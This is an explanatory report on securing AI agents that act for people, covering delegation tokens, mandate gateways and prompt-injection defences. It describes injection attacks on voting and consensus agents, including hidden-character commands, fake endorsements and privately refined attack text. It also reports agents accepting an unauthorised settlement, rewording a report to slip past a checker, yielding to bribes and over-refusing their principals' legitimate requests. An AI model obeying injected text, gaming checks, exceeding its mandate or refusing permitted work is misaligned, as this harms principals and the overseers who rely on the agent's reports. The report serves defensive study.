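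The alternative is delegation with a token, a small signed record that software presents to gain access. In South's model, the token names both the person and the agent. A check of the tax objection could work like this:

1. The homeowner signs in to an identity service that the office trusts and approves the mandate.
2. The agent identifies itself to the service with its own key, which it does not share with the homeowner.
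3. The service issues a signed token. One field names the homeowner as the person represented, and another names the agent as the one acting. The token also lists the permitted acts, the limits and the expiry date.
4. The agent sends the objection with the token, and proves that it holds the key to which the service tied the token.
5. The office checks the signature, the expiry date and whether the homeowner has cancelled the mandate. It then checks that this particular objection falls within the permitted acts and limits.
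6. The office records both names and sends the homeowner a receipt.

The key in step 4 protects against token theft. NIST explains that anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The permissions in step 3 also have to be detailed, because a token that merely grants access to a tax account would let the agent do everything the homeowner can do there. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the widely used OAuth standard, as a way to request narrower permissions.

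#### Handing work to another agent

Agents often pass part of a task to other agents, and each hand-over should reduce the authority that goes with it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact rule. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) consists of the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform. When an agent with scope S₁ hands work to one whose role has scope S₂, the second agent receives:

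S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition that appears in either. If the tax agent may read letters and file an objection, and a translation agent's role lets it read letters and send emails, the translation agent may only read letters. Muruaga also carries forward whatever the first agent has used up, so a limit of one filing applies to all the agents combined. Software outside the agents must calculate these limits, because a compromised sub-agent could miscalculate them on purpose.

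#### Cancelling every copy

An agent can get the narrower token in two main ways, which differ in how easily the principal can cancel it. The agent can request a new token from the identity service, which takes longer but leaves the service in control. With some newer token formats, the agent can make a narrower copy itself, without telling anyone. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in such systems, because a cancellation cannot immediately reach copies that agents have already passed on. One remedy is a shared alert system that identity services use to notify other services when a permission has ended. Another is to limit how many times a token works, which limits the damage if a cancellation arrives late.

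Revoking an agent's authority is easier for tax offices and company meetings than for most recipients. Each filing or vote goes to one body and is usually not urgent, so that body can check the mandate in a central register every time. Once the homeowner has cancelled the entry, the body will reject every copy of the token, including copies nobody knew about. The check does not protect documents the agent has already collected or block its access to other services, such as the homeowner's bank.

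#### Official standards in 2026

No finished official standard covers this whole procedure. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The project would start with agents inside businesses and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. A tax office dealing with a citizen's own agent would fall under that later work.

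*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In November, the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the paper as soliciting comments. NIST has continued its series of articles with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

Industry broadly agrees that each agent still needs unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. Companies asked for these in responses to a separate NIST inquiry, summarised in Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). They regarded NIST's existing identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents. In its own response, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the underlying identity systems as "still maturing".

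In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They cover how services issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). An assessor can use them to evaluate the token, but has no equivalent for judging the mandate or the agent's identity.

### Why the limits must sit outside the model

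An operator could write "never settle a dispute" into the agent's instructions, but a prompt injection could override that instruction. Muruaga therefore treats the problem as one of what the agent has authority to do. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak a document by email, whatever it has read.

In Muruaga's design, every action the agent proposes has to pass through a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds a signed record of the agent's authority, which the model cannot edit. It carries out six checks and blocks the action if any of them fails:

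1. **Identity:** the agent belongs to the recorded chain from the principal.
2. **Scope:** the mandate allows the action, it does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions, and it stays within the numerical limits.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and is not a copy of an old one.
4. **Approval:** a high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action and its details.
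5. **Evidence:** the log is working, so that no action goes unrecorded.
6. **Purpose:** the action fits the purpose that the principal declared at the start.

Muruaga tested the gateway on public collections of simulated attacks. In the most demanding test, which assumed that the attacker had already taken over the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly after the agent's first legitimate step, so the result did not depend on how well the model resisted. For the last row of the table, Muruaga checked 510 prepared attacks from a different collection against the gateway's rules.

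| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records, such as scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Direct harm (separate test) | 100% | 60.4% |

The protection lowered the rate at which agents completed their users' tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them all.

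These results are good, but all the tests were synthetic, and the zeros depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of data-theft attacks in one collection succeeded. Progent, a rival system that also enforces rules outside the model, did about as well in a direct comparison, so the evidence supports the general approach more than this particular design. Companies have begun to sell similar controls. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines limits on running agents with optional hardware monitoring, according to Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*.

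The 60.4% in the last row matters most for votes. Each attack that got through used a single action of a permitted type, and the gateway does not examine the details of such actions. A vote for a merger and a vote against it are the same type of action, so the gateway could pass a vote that hostile text had flipped. Software outside the model can catch the change only if the mandate contains a rule that determines the correct vote.

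The gateway also loses its record of earlier actions when a new session begins, and Muruaga's own tests showed that an attacker could split a forbidden combination of actions across two sessions. A 30-day mandate may cover many sessions, so the count of filings has to be stored with the mandate, preferably at the tax office.

### When the agent tries to settle

Suppose the homeowner's bill is €1,620. On day 4, the agent prepares an objection claiming that the correct amount is €1,240, so the disputed tax is €380. Muruaga's six checks would not compare that sum with the €500 limit, so the gateway needs an extra rule. The gateway should calculate the difference between the office's bill and the amount entered on the form, and ignore any claim about it in the agent's covering letter. The office repeats the check, accepts the objection, marks the one permitted filing as used and sends the homeowner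 a copy.

On day 18, the office offers to reduce the bill by €150 if the homeowner drops the objection. The agent tries to accept. It may have judged the offer reasonable, or a sentence in the office's letter may have misled it. Either way, the gateway blocks the attempt because settlement is not on the list of permitted acts, then records it and notifies the homeowner.

The agent cannot withdraw the objection and file a smaller one, because the mandate forbids withdrawal and the agent has already used its one permitted filing. But it may attach documents, so a persistent agent might attach a letter stating that the homeowner accepts the offer. The gateway would let the letter through because attaching a document is a permitted act.

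Only the office can close this gap. It should recognise a settlement only if it arrives on the settlement form, either from the homeowner in person or under a mandate that lists settlement. The express ban on settlement also helps, because an office that has received a mandate containing it would find it hard to rely on apparent authority.

The agent should instead forward the offer to the homeowner, who can accept it personally or sign a second mandate for that offer alone. Tapping "approve" in the agent's app would not be enough under Muruaga's design, because every check has to pass and so an approval cannot add an act that the scope leaves out.

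On day 30 the agent's authority ends, but the objection is still open. If the office asks for more evidence on day 35, nobody may be watching for the letter. The homeowner therefore needs a warning before the agent's authority ends, and after that the office should write to the homeowner directly.

### Agents that do not declare themselves

All of this assumes that the agent presents a mandate. Some agents operate the principal's own browser, and the office may then receive the same login, cookies and device signals as it would from the homeowner. In *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital recommends planning for both kinds. A service should make three checks on every consequential request:

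- Who sent this? The service checks the operator's digital signature.
- What did the person allow? The service checks that the permission covers this exact act and is still valid.
- Is the act within the service's own limits? The service applies caps, and asks the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

An undeclared agent offers no evidence for the first two checks. Software that looks for automated behaviour may sometimes detect the agent, but it cannot tell whether the homeowner authorised it. The third check still works because it limits the act no matter who performs it. Loosemore adds a receipt and a way to undo the result, and advises services to treat a logged-in session as proof that someone controls the account, not that a human took the action.

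For the tax settlement, the office would ask the homeowner to confirm that they accept the sum and give up the right to object. The request has to go somewhere the agent cannot reach. An agent that can read the homeowner's email could use a confirmation link sent there, and the Estonian voting research showed that malware can copy a PIN typed on an infected computer. A confirmation on a separate device, with a fingerprint or an identity card, would be harder for the agent to give.

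If declared agents face strict checks while undeclared ones pass as their users, operators have a reason not to declare their agents. The office should therefore apply its limits on serious acts to everyone and make the declared route more convenient. NIST likewise says the secure path for consumers will have to be the easy one.

Loosemore sees early payment schemes as evidence that signed permissions can work. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, the user signs a general instruction, then either signs approval of a specific purchase or lets the agent approve one that exactly meets the instruction's conditions. Loosemore does not know whether this approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing, where a request has no shopping basket or price to check. Signed permissions also would not reduce the number of requests. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality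 rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began filing them, and the office would have had just as much work if each objection had come with a valid mandate.

### Too many approval requests

Asking the principal to confirm an act protects them only if they read the question. South expects that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people will approve constant requests by reflex. NIST compares this to a known attack in which someone with a stolen staff password sends approval prompts to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. An agent that asks too often trains its principal to accept prompts without reading them, even when there is no attacker. The record then shows that the principal agreed to an act they never considered, which may leave them worse off in a dispute than if they had approved nothing. NIST also warns that agents can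 use requests for further information to obtain passwords.

One solution is to settle routine matters in the mandate and ask only about serious acts. Muruaga gives each action an impact score:

I(a) = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × reach of the damage + w₃ × sensitivity of the data

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the gateway asks for approval if the score exceeds a threshold. The weights and the threshold are matters of judgement. Muruaga's tests cannot show where to set them, because the simulated approver never got tired or careless.

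In the tax example, the homeowner should have to decide only twice, when signing the mandate and when answering the settlement offer. Everything else can arrive as a notice that needs no reply. The agent can carry on with other work while it waits for an answer, but silence has to count as a refusal. An assessor can test whether people still consider requests before approving them by occasionally sending volunteers a request they ought to refuse and counting how many approve it.

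## Preventing hostile text from changing the agent's decision

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the principal's mandate and a company's circular as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a likely continuation of the whole. Operators mark where the instructions end and the document begins, and developers train models to give the instructions priority. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a sentence in the document, but neither rules it out. Quotation marks could have made the Washington voting server treat a file name purely as data, but a language model has no separate channel for data and interprets a circular with the same ability it uses to interpret an order.

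A voting agent has to read proposals written by people who want them to pass, whereas an assistant that sorts email could ignore messages from strangers and lose little. Campaigns write ballot arguments, and in a benefits appeal, the office that refused the claim writes much of the file. These writers are entitled to persuade, so a ballot argument can properly end with the instruction "Vote yes." The agent should weigh the argument without obeying that instruction, which is harder than ignoring the whole document.

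### Hall's test of two voting agents

*I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes two voting agents that the political scientist Andy Hall built and attacked soon after JPMorgan's plans for Proxy IQ became public. The first was a personal agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions that summarised Hall's views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. Hall gave it a deliberately contentious shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting against it, for reasons that Hall shared.

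Hall then added a message in characters that are invisible to people but that a model reads like any other text. The message contained an order to vote in favour and false claims that large investors and both main proxy advisers supported the proposal. The agent now recommended voting in favour. In Hall's experience, advanced models often notice such hidden text and warn the user, but the attack still sometimes works.

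The second agent ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and imitated the proxy adviser ISS. Hall wrote ISS's principles into the agent's instructions and compared its recommendations with ISS's on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the two agreed on over 90% of the proposals. Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often they agreed.

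This time Hall reframed the proposals without hiding anything. Various reframings swayed an agent that lacked the ISS principles, while the ISS agent mostly resisted. The ISS agent did change its recommendation on a proposal asking Disney to report on its diversity efforts, which both it and ISS had opposed. It supported the proposal after Hall added a section that offered a framework for evaluating it, described the subject as a priority for institutional investors and said that major asset managers supported such ideas.

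The test was very small. Each attack changed the recommendation on one proposal, and Hall does not report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. Agreement on over 90% of 35 proposals means at least 32, and 32 out of 35 is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 97%. Hall also concedes that shareholder proposals have a regular format, in which the extra section would look out of place. The test does show that someone who is "not a hacker" could find a working attack in about ten minutes. It also suggests two defences, because the agent with detailed principles was harder to sway and both successful attacks included claims about who supported the proposal.

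### Attacks on summaries of public opinion

A larger experiment dealt with systems that read several people's opinions and write a statement meant to reflect the group's view. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, which they revised in February 2026, used opinions from a British deliberation experiment held in 2023. Each item consisted of a policy question beginning with "Should" and three to six written answers. The researchers tested 62 questions as follows:

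1. A model wrote a consensus statement from the genuine opinions.
2. The researchers overwrote one opinion with an attack, and the model wrote a new statement.
3. A second program classified each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing or ambiguous, and the researchers counted how often the classification stayed the same.

Up to 80 attacks were prepared for each item. Some ordered the model to drop its task, while others imitated the end of the task and then set a new one. The attacks argued for or against the policy and used five kinds of rhetoric: emotional appeals, invented authorities, false statistics, direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible. All three models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B, were vulnerable, especially when opinions were evenly balanced. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals or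 false statistics.

One of the researchers later repeated the experiment with seven small models. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis, gives the success rates:

| Direction of the attack | Original statement | Share that moved in the attacker's direction |
|---|---|---|
| For the policy | Ambiguous | 79.2% |
| For the policy | Disagreed | 58% |
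| Against the policy | Ambiguous | 49.2% |
| Against the policy | Agreed | 35.3% |

In nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than attacks favouring those of left-wing parties that want independence from the UK. A security test that uses attacks in only one political direction could therefore miss the ones that succeed more often.

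The design may exaggerate the effect on balanced groups. If four people are split two against two and an attack replaces one opinion, the remaining three opinions have a two-to-one majority even if the model ignores the attack.

Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to Llama 3.1 8B, one on top of another:

| Defences in place | Statements that no longer matched |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
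| The system also reduces each opinion to a position and a few bullet points | 41.6% |
| The model has also had training in counting the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught over 99% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet it lowered the failure rate by only about ten percentage points. A deleted attack cannot influence the model, so most of the remaining failures must have another cause, most likely that the model counts badly. That would also explain why training it to count helped most. Giving it a calculator instead lowered the failure rate to 29.6%. An operator who sees an agent make wrong decisions under attack should therefore first check how often it makes them when it is not under attack.

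With the full defence, the trained model classified about 15% of groups differently from the original model even when no attack was present. The researchers call this over-refusal, although some of the changes may have been corrections.

### Injection results for current models

The models in those experiments were small or are now old, and the best current ones resist injection much better. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's testing, includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks from public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. On an earlier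 Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5, the model behind Hall's personal agent, 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

A fixed set of attacks is an easier test than an attacker who adapts, so Anthropic also used Gray Swan's attack program, which adapts its attacks based on earlier failures. In the coding and screen-control tests, the program had 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test used attacks that had worked on an older model, with ten attempts per scenario.

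| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attack program | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attack program | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Web browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

Anthropic considers that the stronger coding attacker had an unrealistic advantage, because it had trained on the same scenarios. All its successes came on requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter suspects that a request involves hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. So a principal who authorises an agent because its model scored well may get a decision from a weaker model. Security tests should cover every model that can answer in place of the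 agent's usual one.

Other recent results are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in outside material. That is about one failure in 35, compared with one in 10,000 for direct attacks. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

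In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The best models have improved a great deal since then. But even the 0% in the browser test came from only 110 scenarios, so the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as 2.7%.

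These figures also don't show how often hostile text reverses a vote. Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions such as leaking private data, deleting files and making unauthorised payments. Operators therefore need to run their own test by inserting attacks into real proposals and counting how often the decision changes. The attacks have to be varied, because a large collection may repeat the same one many times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

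### What a low success rate means at scale

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 63%.

Real attempts are often not independent, because some tasks are easy to attack and others resist every attempt. The formula then overstates the risk. VentureBeat reports that in screen-control tests in February 2026, the first attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 86% within ten attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% within 200. The formula fits Fable 5.1 well. The attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. From that rate, the formula predicts that the attacker would break about 1.9 of the 14 screen-control scenarios, and the attacker broke two.

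If a voting agent is on public sale, an attacker can buy a copy, make all 200 attempts on it in private and put only the text that worked into the proposal, so the operator would see a single document. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually do not know the system they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but neither point offers much protection to such an agent.

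That document then reaches every agent at once. If 400,000 agents read one ballot text and 1% of them flip from no to yes, the 4,000 switched votes move the margin by 8,000, more than twice the margin that decided the last upper-house seat in New South Wales in 2015. If 1% of the agents instead made random errors, equally likely to go either way, the margin would typically move by only about 130 votes.

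The 1% rate is an average across texts. If the agents all use the same model, one text in a hundred could flip nearly every agent that would have voted no, while the other 99 flip none. Test reports should therefore give the result for the most damaging text as well as the average.

### Separating the plan from the text

Hidden text is the easiest attack to deal with. The operator can strip out invisible characters, or turn each page into an image and have the agent read only what a person would see. Reading from images introduces some errors, especially in tables, and does not protect against hostile text that is visible on the page.

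A more ambitious approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. The best-known example is CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. For the instruction "vote against any pay package above $20 million", it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only the principal's instruction. It writes a short program: find the size of the pay package, compare it with $20 million, then submit the vote.
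2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the company's proposal and returns the figure.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of which values came from untrusted text and blocks any use of them that the security rules forbid.

Text in the proposal cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. It can at most make the second model return a wrong figure, which software can compare with the company's official filing. Peters-Gill and colleagues have extended the design to teams of agents. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026), no attack succeeded on one benchmark in their tests, and on another the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with separate safeguards for each agent.

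The agent loses flexibility because the planning model has to foresee the whole task before anyone reads the documents. If the benefits office requests a document that the plan did not include, the agent must stop or ask the principal. Someone also has to write the security rules, and the additional model calls cost money.

For votes, the design has a larger gap. Suppose the instruction is "support climate protection". The program must query the second model about whether the proposal protects the climate, and that model processes the whole text, including any attack. If it wrongly returns yes, the software receives a valid answer to a permitted question and casts the vote. The software has followed its plan, so a benchmark that counts only unauthorised actions would record no successful attack. Separation protects the decision only as far as the principal has reduced it to questions with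 checkable answers. Enforcing the mandate outside the model has the same limit.

### Reducing a proposal to facts

Many decisions are less clear-cut than applying a pay limit but more so than pursuing a broad aim such as climate protection. For these, the agent can first reduce the proposal to a short form that records, for example, what the company would have to do, by when, at what cost, and whether the vote binds the board. One model fills in the form, and another decides from the form alone. Hall similarly advises building the agent's instructions around what a proposal would require rather than what people claim about it.

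How much protection this gives depends on what the fields may contain. A field that accepts only a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list leaves an attacker little room, but a free-text field can carry an attack through to the second model. The bullet points in Gudiño-Rosero's system were free text, which may be one reason they lowered the failure rate by only about six points. The thesis also warns that summaries lose nuance and that the model writing them may invent details or add its own slant.

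The choice of fields can also bias the result. A form that records what a measure costs but not what it achieves will favour rejection, even if every entry is accurate. The principal should therefore approve the fields as part of the mandate, before anyone knows which proposals will come up. For important votes, each entry should cite the passage it came from, so that a person can check the form without reading the whole document.

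### Ignoring claims of support

Hall thinks the personal agent changed its recommendation because it believed the invented endorsements, and suggests training agents to discount them. A stricter approach would delete every statement about who supports a proposal before the agent judges it. If the principal wants to follow an endorser, such as a trade union or an environmental group, the agent can look up that organisation's recommendation on its own site.

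Withholding endorsements from the agent is easy, but endorsements are useful. Many voters sensibly rely on organisations they trust when they lack the time to study a measure, and an agent without endorsements may judge the measure less well. The defence also covers only one kind of attack. In Gudiño and colleagues' experiment, direct orders worked better than citing invented authorities.

A detector can look for such orders, but they are harder to identify in ballot arguments than in the survey answers from that experiment, because campaigns routinely tell readers how to vote. If the software deletes an entire argument over one suspicious sentence, the agent won't consider that side's case. It would be fairer to remove only that sentence and tell the principal. Attackers can also study any published detector and write text that gets past it, as Gudiño-Rosero points out.

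### Warning when rewording changes the answer

Hall also proposes that software alert users when small changes in a proposal's wording reverse the recommendation. To do this, the operator has a model rewrite the proposal several times without changing its substance, for example by reordering the sections or replacing loaded terms. The agent judges every version. If its answers differ, it warns the principal instead of voting.

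An agent can give different answers to identical text, so the operator first has to measure how often that happens. If an agent supports a proposal in 90% of runs, five runs will all agree only 59% of the time. A rule that requires unanimity would therefore raise a warning 41% of the time even if wording had no effect, and the principal would soon ignore the warnings. A better rule compares repeated runs on the original with repeated runs on each rewritten version, and warns only if the share of yes answers differs by more than chance would explain. This could take dozens of runs per proposal, which is practical for a merger vote but perhaps not for 3,000 routine votes.

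The operator should also test the agent with reworded versions of the principal's instructions. Hall's ISS agent changed some of its answers when the emphasis in its instructions changed, without any attacker involved. If two phrasings that mean the same to the principal lead to different votes, the mandate is too vague.

Rewording tests cannot catch an attack that remains after the rewriting. The model that rewrites the proposal also reads the hostile text, and may repeat a false claim or a slant in every version. The agent would then give the same wrong answer each time, and the principal would mistake its consistency for reliability.

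### Biased but legitimate wording

All these defences are weakest against wording that breaks no rule. One campaign may say a housing measure would "protect neighbourhoods from overdevelopment" while another says it would "block new homes", and both descriptions may be accurate. Choosing the more favourable description is ordinary politics, and no detector should delete such wording. Human voters respond to it as well.

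Agents make the influence of wording easier to exploit. Hall imagines a campaign in 2028 that drafts a ballot measure with AI readers in mind and tests its phrases on the major models, much as campaigns now test phrases on focus groups. A campaign could compare thousands of drafts for very little money, and if most voters' agents ran on three or four models, the winning draft would influence a large share of those agents in the same way. Using several models would help only if the same wording did not sway all of them.

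A principal can set a standard for telling persuasion of an agent from manipulation, a line that software cannot draw. Information that would change the principal's mind should be able to change the agent's vote, but a change of phrasing alone should not. To apply this standard, the agent can read the opposing argument alongside the proposal, then judge the measure twice, once in its supporters' words and once in its opponents'. Where officials publish a neutral analysis of costs and legal effects, as they do for California's ballot propositions, the agent can take its facts from that analysis.

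If the two judgements differ, the agent should abstain or return the decision to the principal with both descriptions. The judgements will differ most often when the arguments are closely balanced, so an agent that returned very few such decisions would be suspect. An assessor can test the agent by giving it proposals that the principal finds difficult, each in both wordings, and counting how many votes change without a warning.

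## Testing whether the agent resists bribes and pressure

Suppose a company's circular openly offers a $5 credit to every holder who votes yes. This is a bribe delivered through the agent's inputs. Unlike a prompt injection, it gives the agent a reason, which may be true, instead of a false command. Stripping out hidden text would not remove the offer, and an accurate summary of the proposal would include it.

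*Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that the claim "airline tickets are 10% cheaper here" could lead a ticket-buying agent to send money to the website's owner, just as an injected order to transfer money could. The difference between the two matters to a tester because a filter that looks for commands may ignore an offer. Website rules also offer little protection. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) surveyed 15 platforms and found that all require advertisers' claims about themselves to be true, but none forbids content engineered to steer an AI agent.

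### Who receives the benefit

| Recipient | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A promise that voting yes will raise its performance score | Ignore the offer and report it |
| The operator | A commission for each vote in a company's favour | Decide as if there were no commission, which the operator must disclose |
| The principal | A $5 credit for holders who vote yes | Report the offer and accept nothing without authority |

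Offers to the principal are the hardest to judge. The tax office's offer to cut the homeowner's bill by €150 in return for dropping the objection was a legitimate settlement, even though it tied a benefit to a decision. An agent told only to serve a shareholder's interests might accept the $5 too, but selling the vote may be unlawful, and the result of the vote binds every other shareholder. The mandate should therefore forbid the agent to trade a vote for any benefit, and let the principal decide on settlements.

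*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) accepts that promising an agent a reward in a prompt can change its behaviour, even though the reward has no units, recorded balance or enforcement. AI agents also arguably lack the self-interest on which incentives normally rely, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025). *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that incentives built into the structure of bargaining and committee tasks affected what models did, but that merely stating an incentive does not bind a model to it.

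An operator can create such an incentive by accident. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that behaved worse under vague performance targets than under explicit orders. In one case, GLM-5.1 had to flag legal risks in contracts, but a checking program rejected reports containing words such as "GDPR" and "penalties". The agent reworded its report to avoid those words and did not point out the conflict. An operator that scores a benefits agent by the number of cases it closes gives it a similar reason to accept a poor settlement.

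### Experiments with direct bribes

Few experiments offer an agent a benefit for a particular decision, and none is known to involve an agent that votes shares or files claims. The closest is *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a study of 4,320 five-player games. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 points and could put some into a common pool, which the game multiplied and shared equally. One player, the leader, could fine the others. In two-thirds of the games, the other players could also offer the leader points, and the leader could accept them and still impose a fine.

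The table gives the average fines that leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed on members who contributed nothing, in games without public disclosure.

| Leader's instructions | Fine without an offer | Fine with an offer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own points | 7.7 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 | 81% |
| Put the group first if the two conflict | 2.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

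When everyone could see the past contributions, offers and fines, the leniency continued and members' offers to leaders at least tripled. In groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, members rarely offered anything and leaders showed no comparable leniency. Because there were so few offers, this is weak evidence that the model resists bribes.

These leaders were easier to bribe than a typical voting agent would be, because the researchers had told every player to maximise its own points. Members also chose whether to offer a bribe, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who did not. The result is still a reason for operators not to give an agent a score or balance that outsiders can add to. It also shows that telling an agent to put others first may not cancel the effect of such a score.

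Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, placed agents in simulated government posts and scored 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking and abuse. Among models whose scores had not reached the limit of the scale, the structure of authority affected corruption more than the choice of model did. An assessor should therefore test the agent under the mandate and controls it will actually have.

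### PrincipalBench: pressure without payment

People who want something from an agent can also press it with flattery, deadlines or repeated questions. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, measure the effect with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 situations in which an agent represents a principal while talking to someone whose interests may conflict with the principal's. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes bills by phone. The benchmark covers six kinds of failure:

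- **Leakage:** the agent reveals a private fact, such as the lowest price a car seller would accept.
- **Capitulation:** it gives up the principal's position under pressure, for example after an ultimatum.
- **Posture:** it hints that the principal is in a hurry or willing to give way.
- **Authoring:** it puts the secret or the concession into a document it drafts.
- **Moderation:** it exposes somebody else's secret, such as the name of another witness.
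- **Sanity:** it refuses a proper request from its own principal, such as summarising the principal's notes.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the situations, each under three sets of instructions, and repeated the whole test five times. They used a judge model to determine whether each conversation had harmed the principal.

| Model | Conversations with harm |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5% |
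| Mistral Large | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 75.3% |

The three models with the highest rates leaked secrets in 3% of conversations but refused legitimate requests in 67%. The nine models with the lowest rates leaked secrets in 12% and refused legitimate requests in 14%. A benefits agent that behaved like GPT-5 in this test might refuse to file a claim, even though it would keep the claimant's secrets.

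Most of the models in the table now have successors, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.1. The old scores are a poor guide to the new models, because results varied between releases from the same developer. For example, Qwen3 32B was in the low-harm group, but the newer Qwen3.5 27B had the highest rate.

Li and Shi tried to reduce harm by giving models written rules, such as treating the other party as an unverified stranger, and by training small models to imitate a larger one that followed those rules. In their comparisons, versions that leaked less generally refused more of the principal's own requests, and none did well on both. The rules helped Qwen3 32B but worsened the models that already refused too much.

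Agents refused some requests because they mistook their principal for the other party. A simpler measure, labeling each message to identify who the agent was talking to, reduced wrongful refusals from nine of 12 test conversations to three. The label still worked when the other party tried to fake it. Operators can add these labels with ordinary software.

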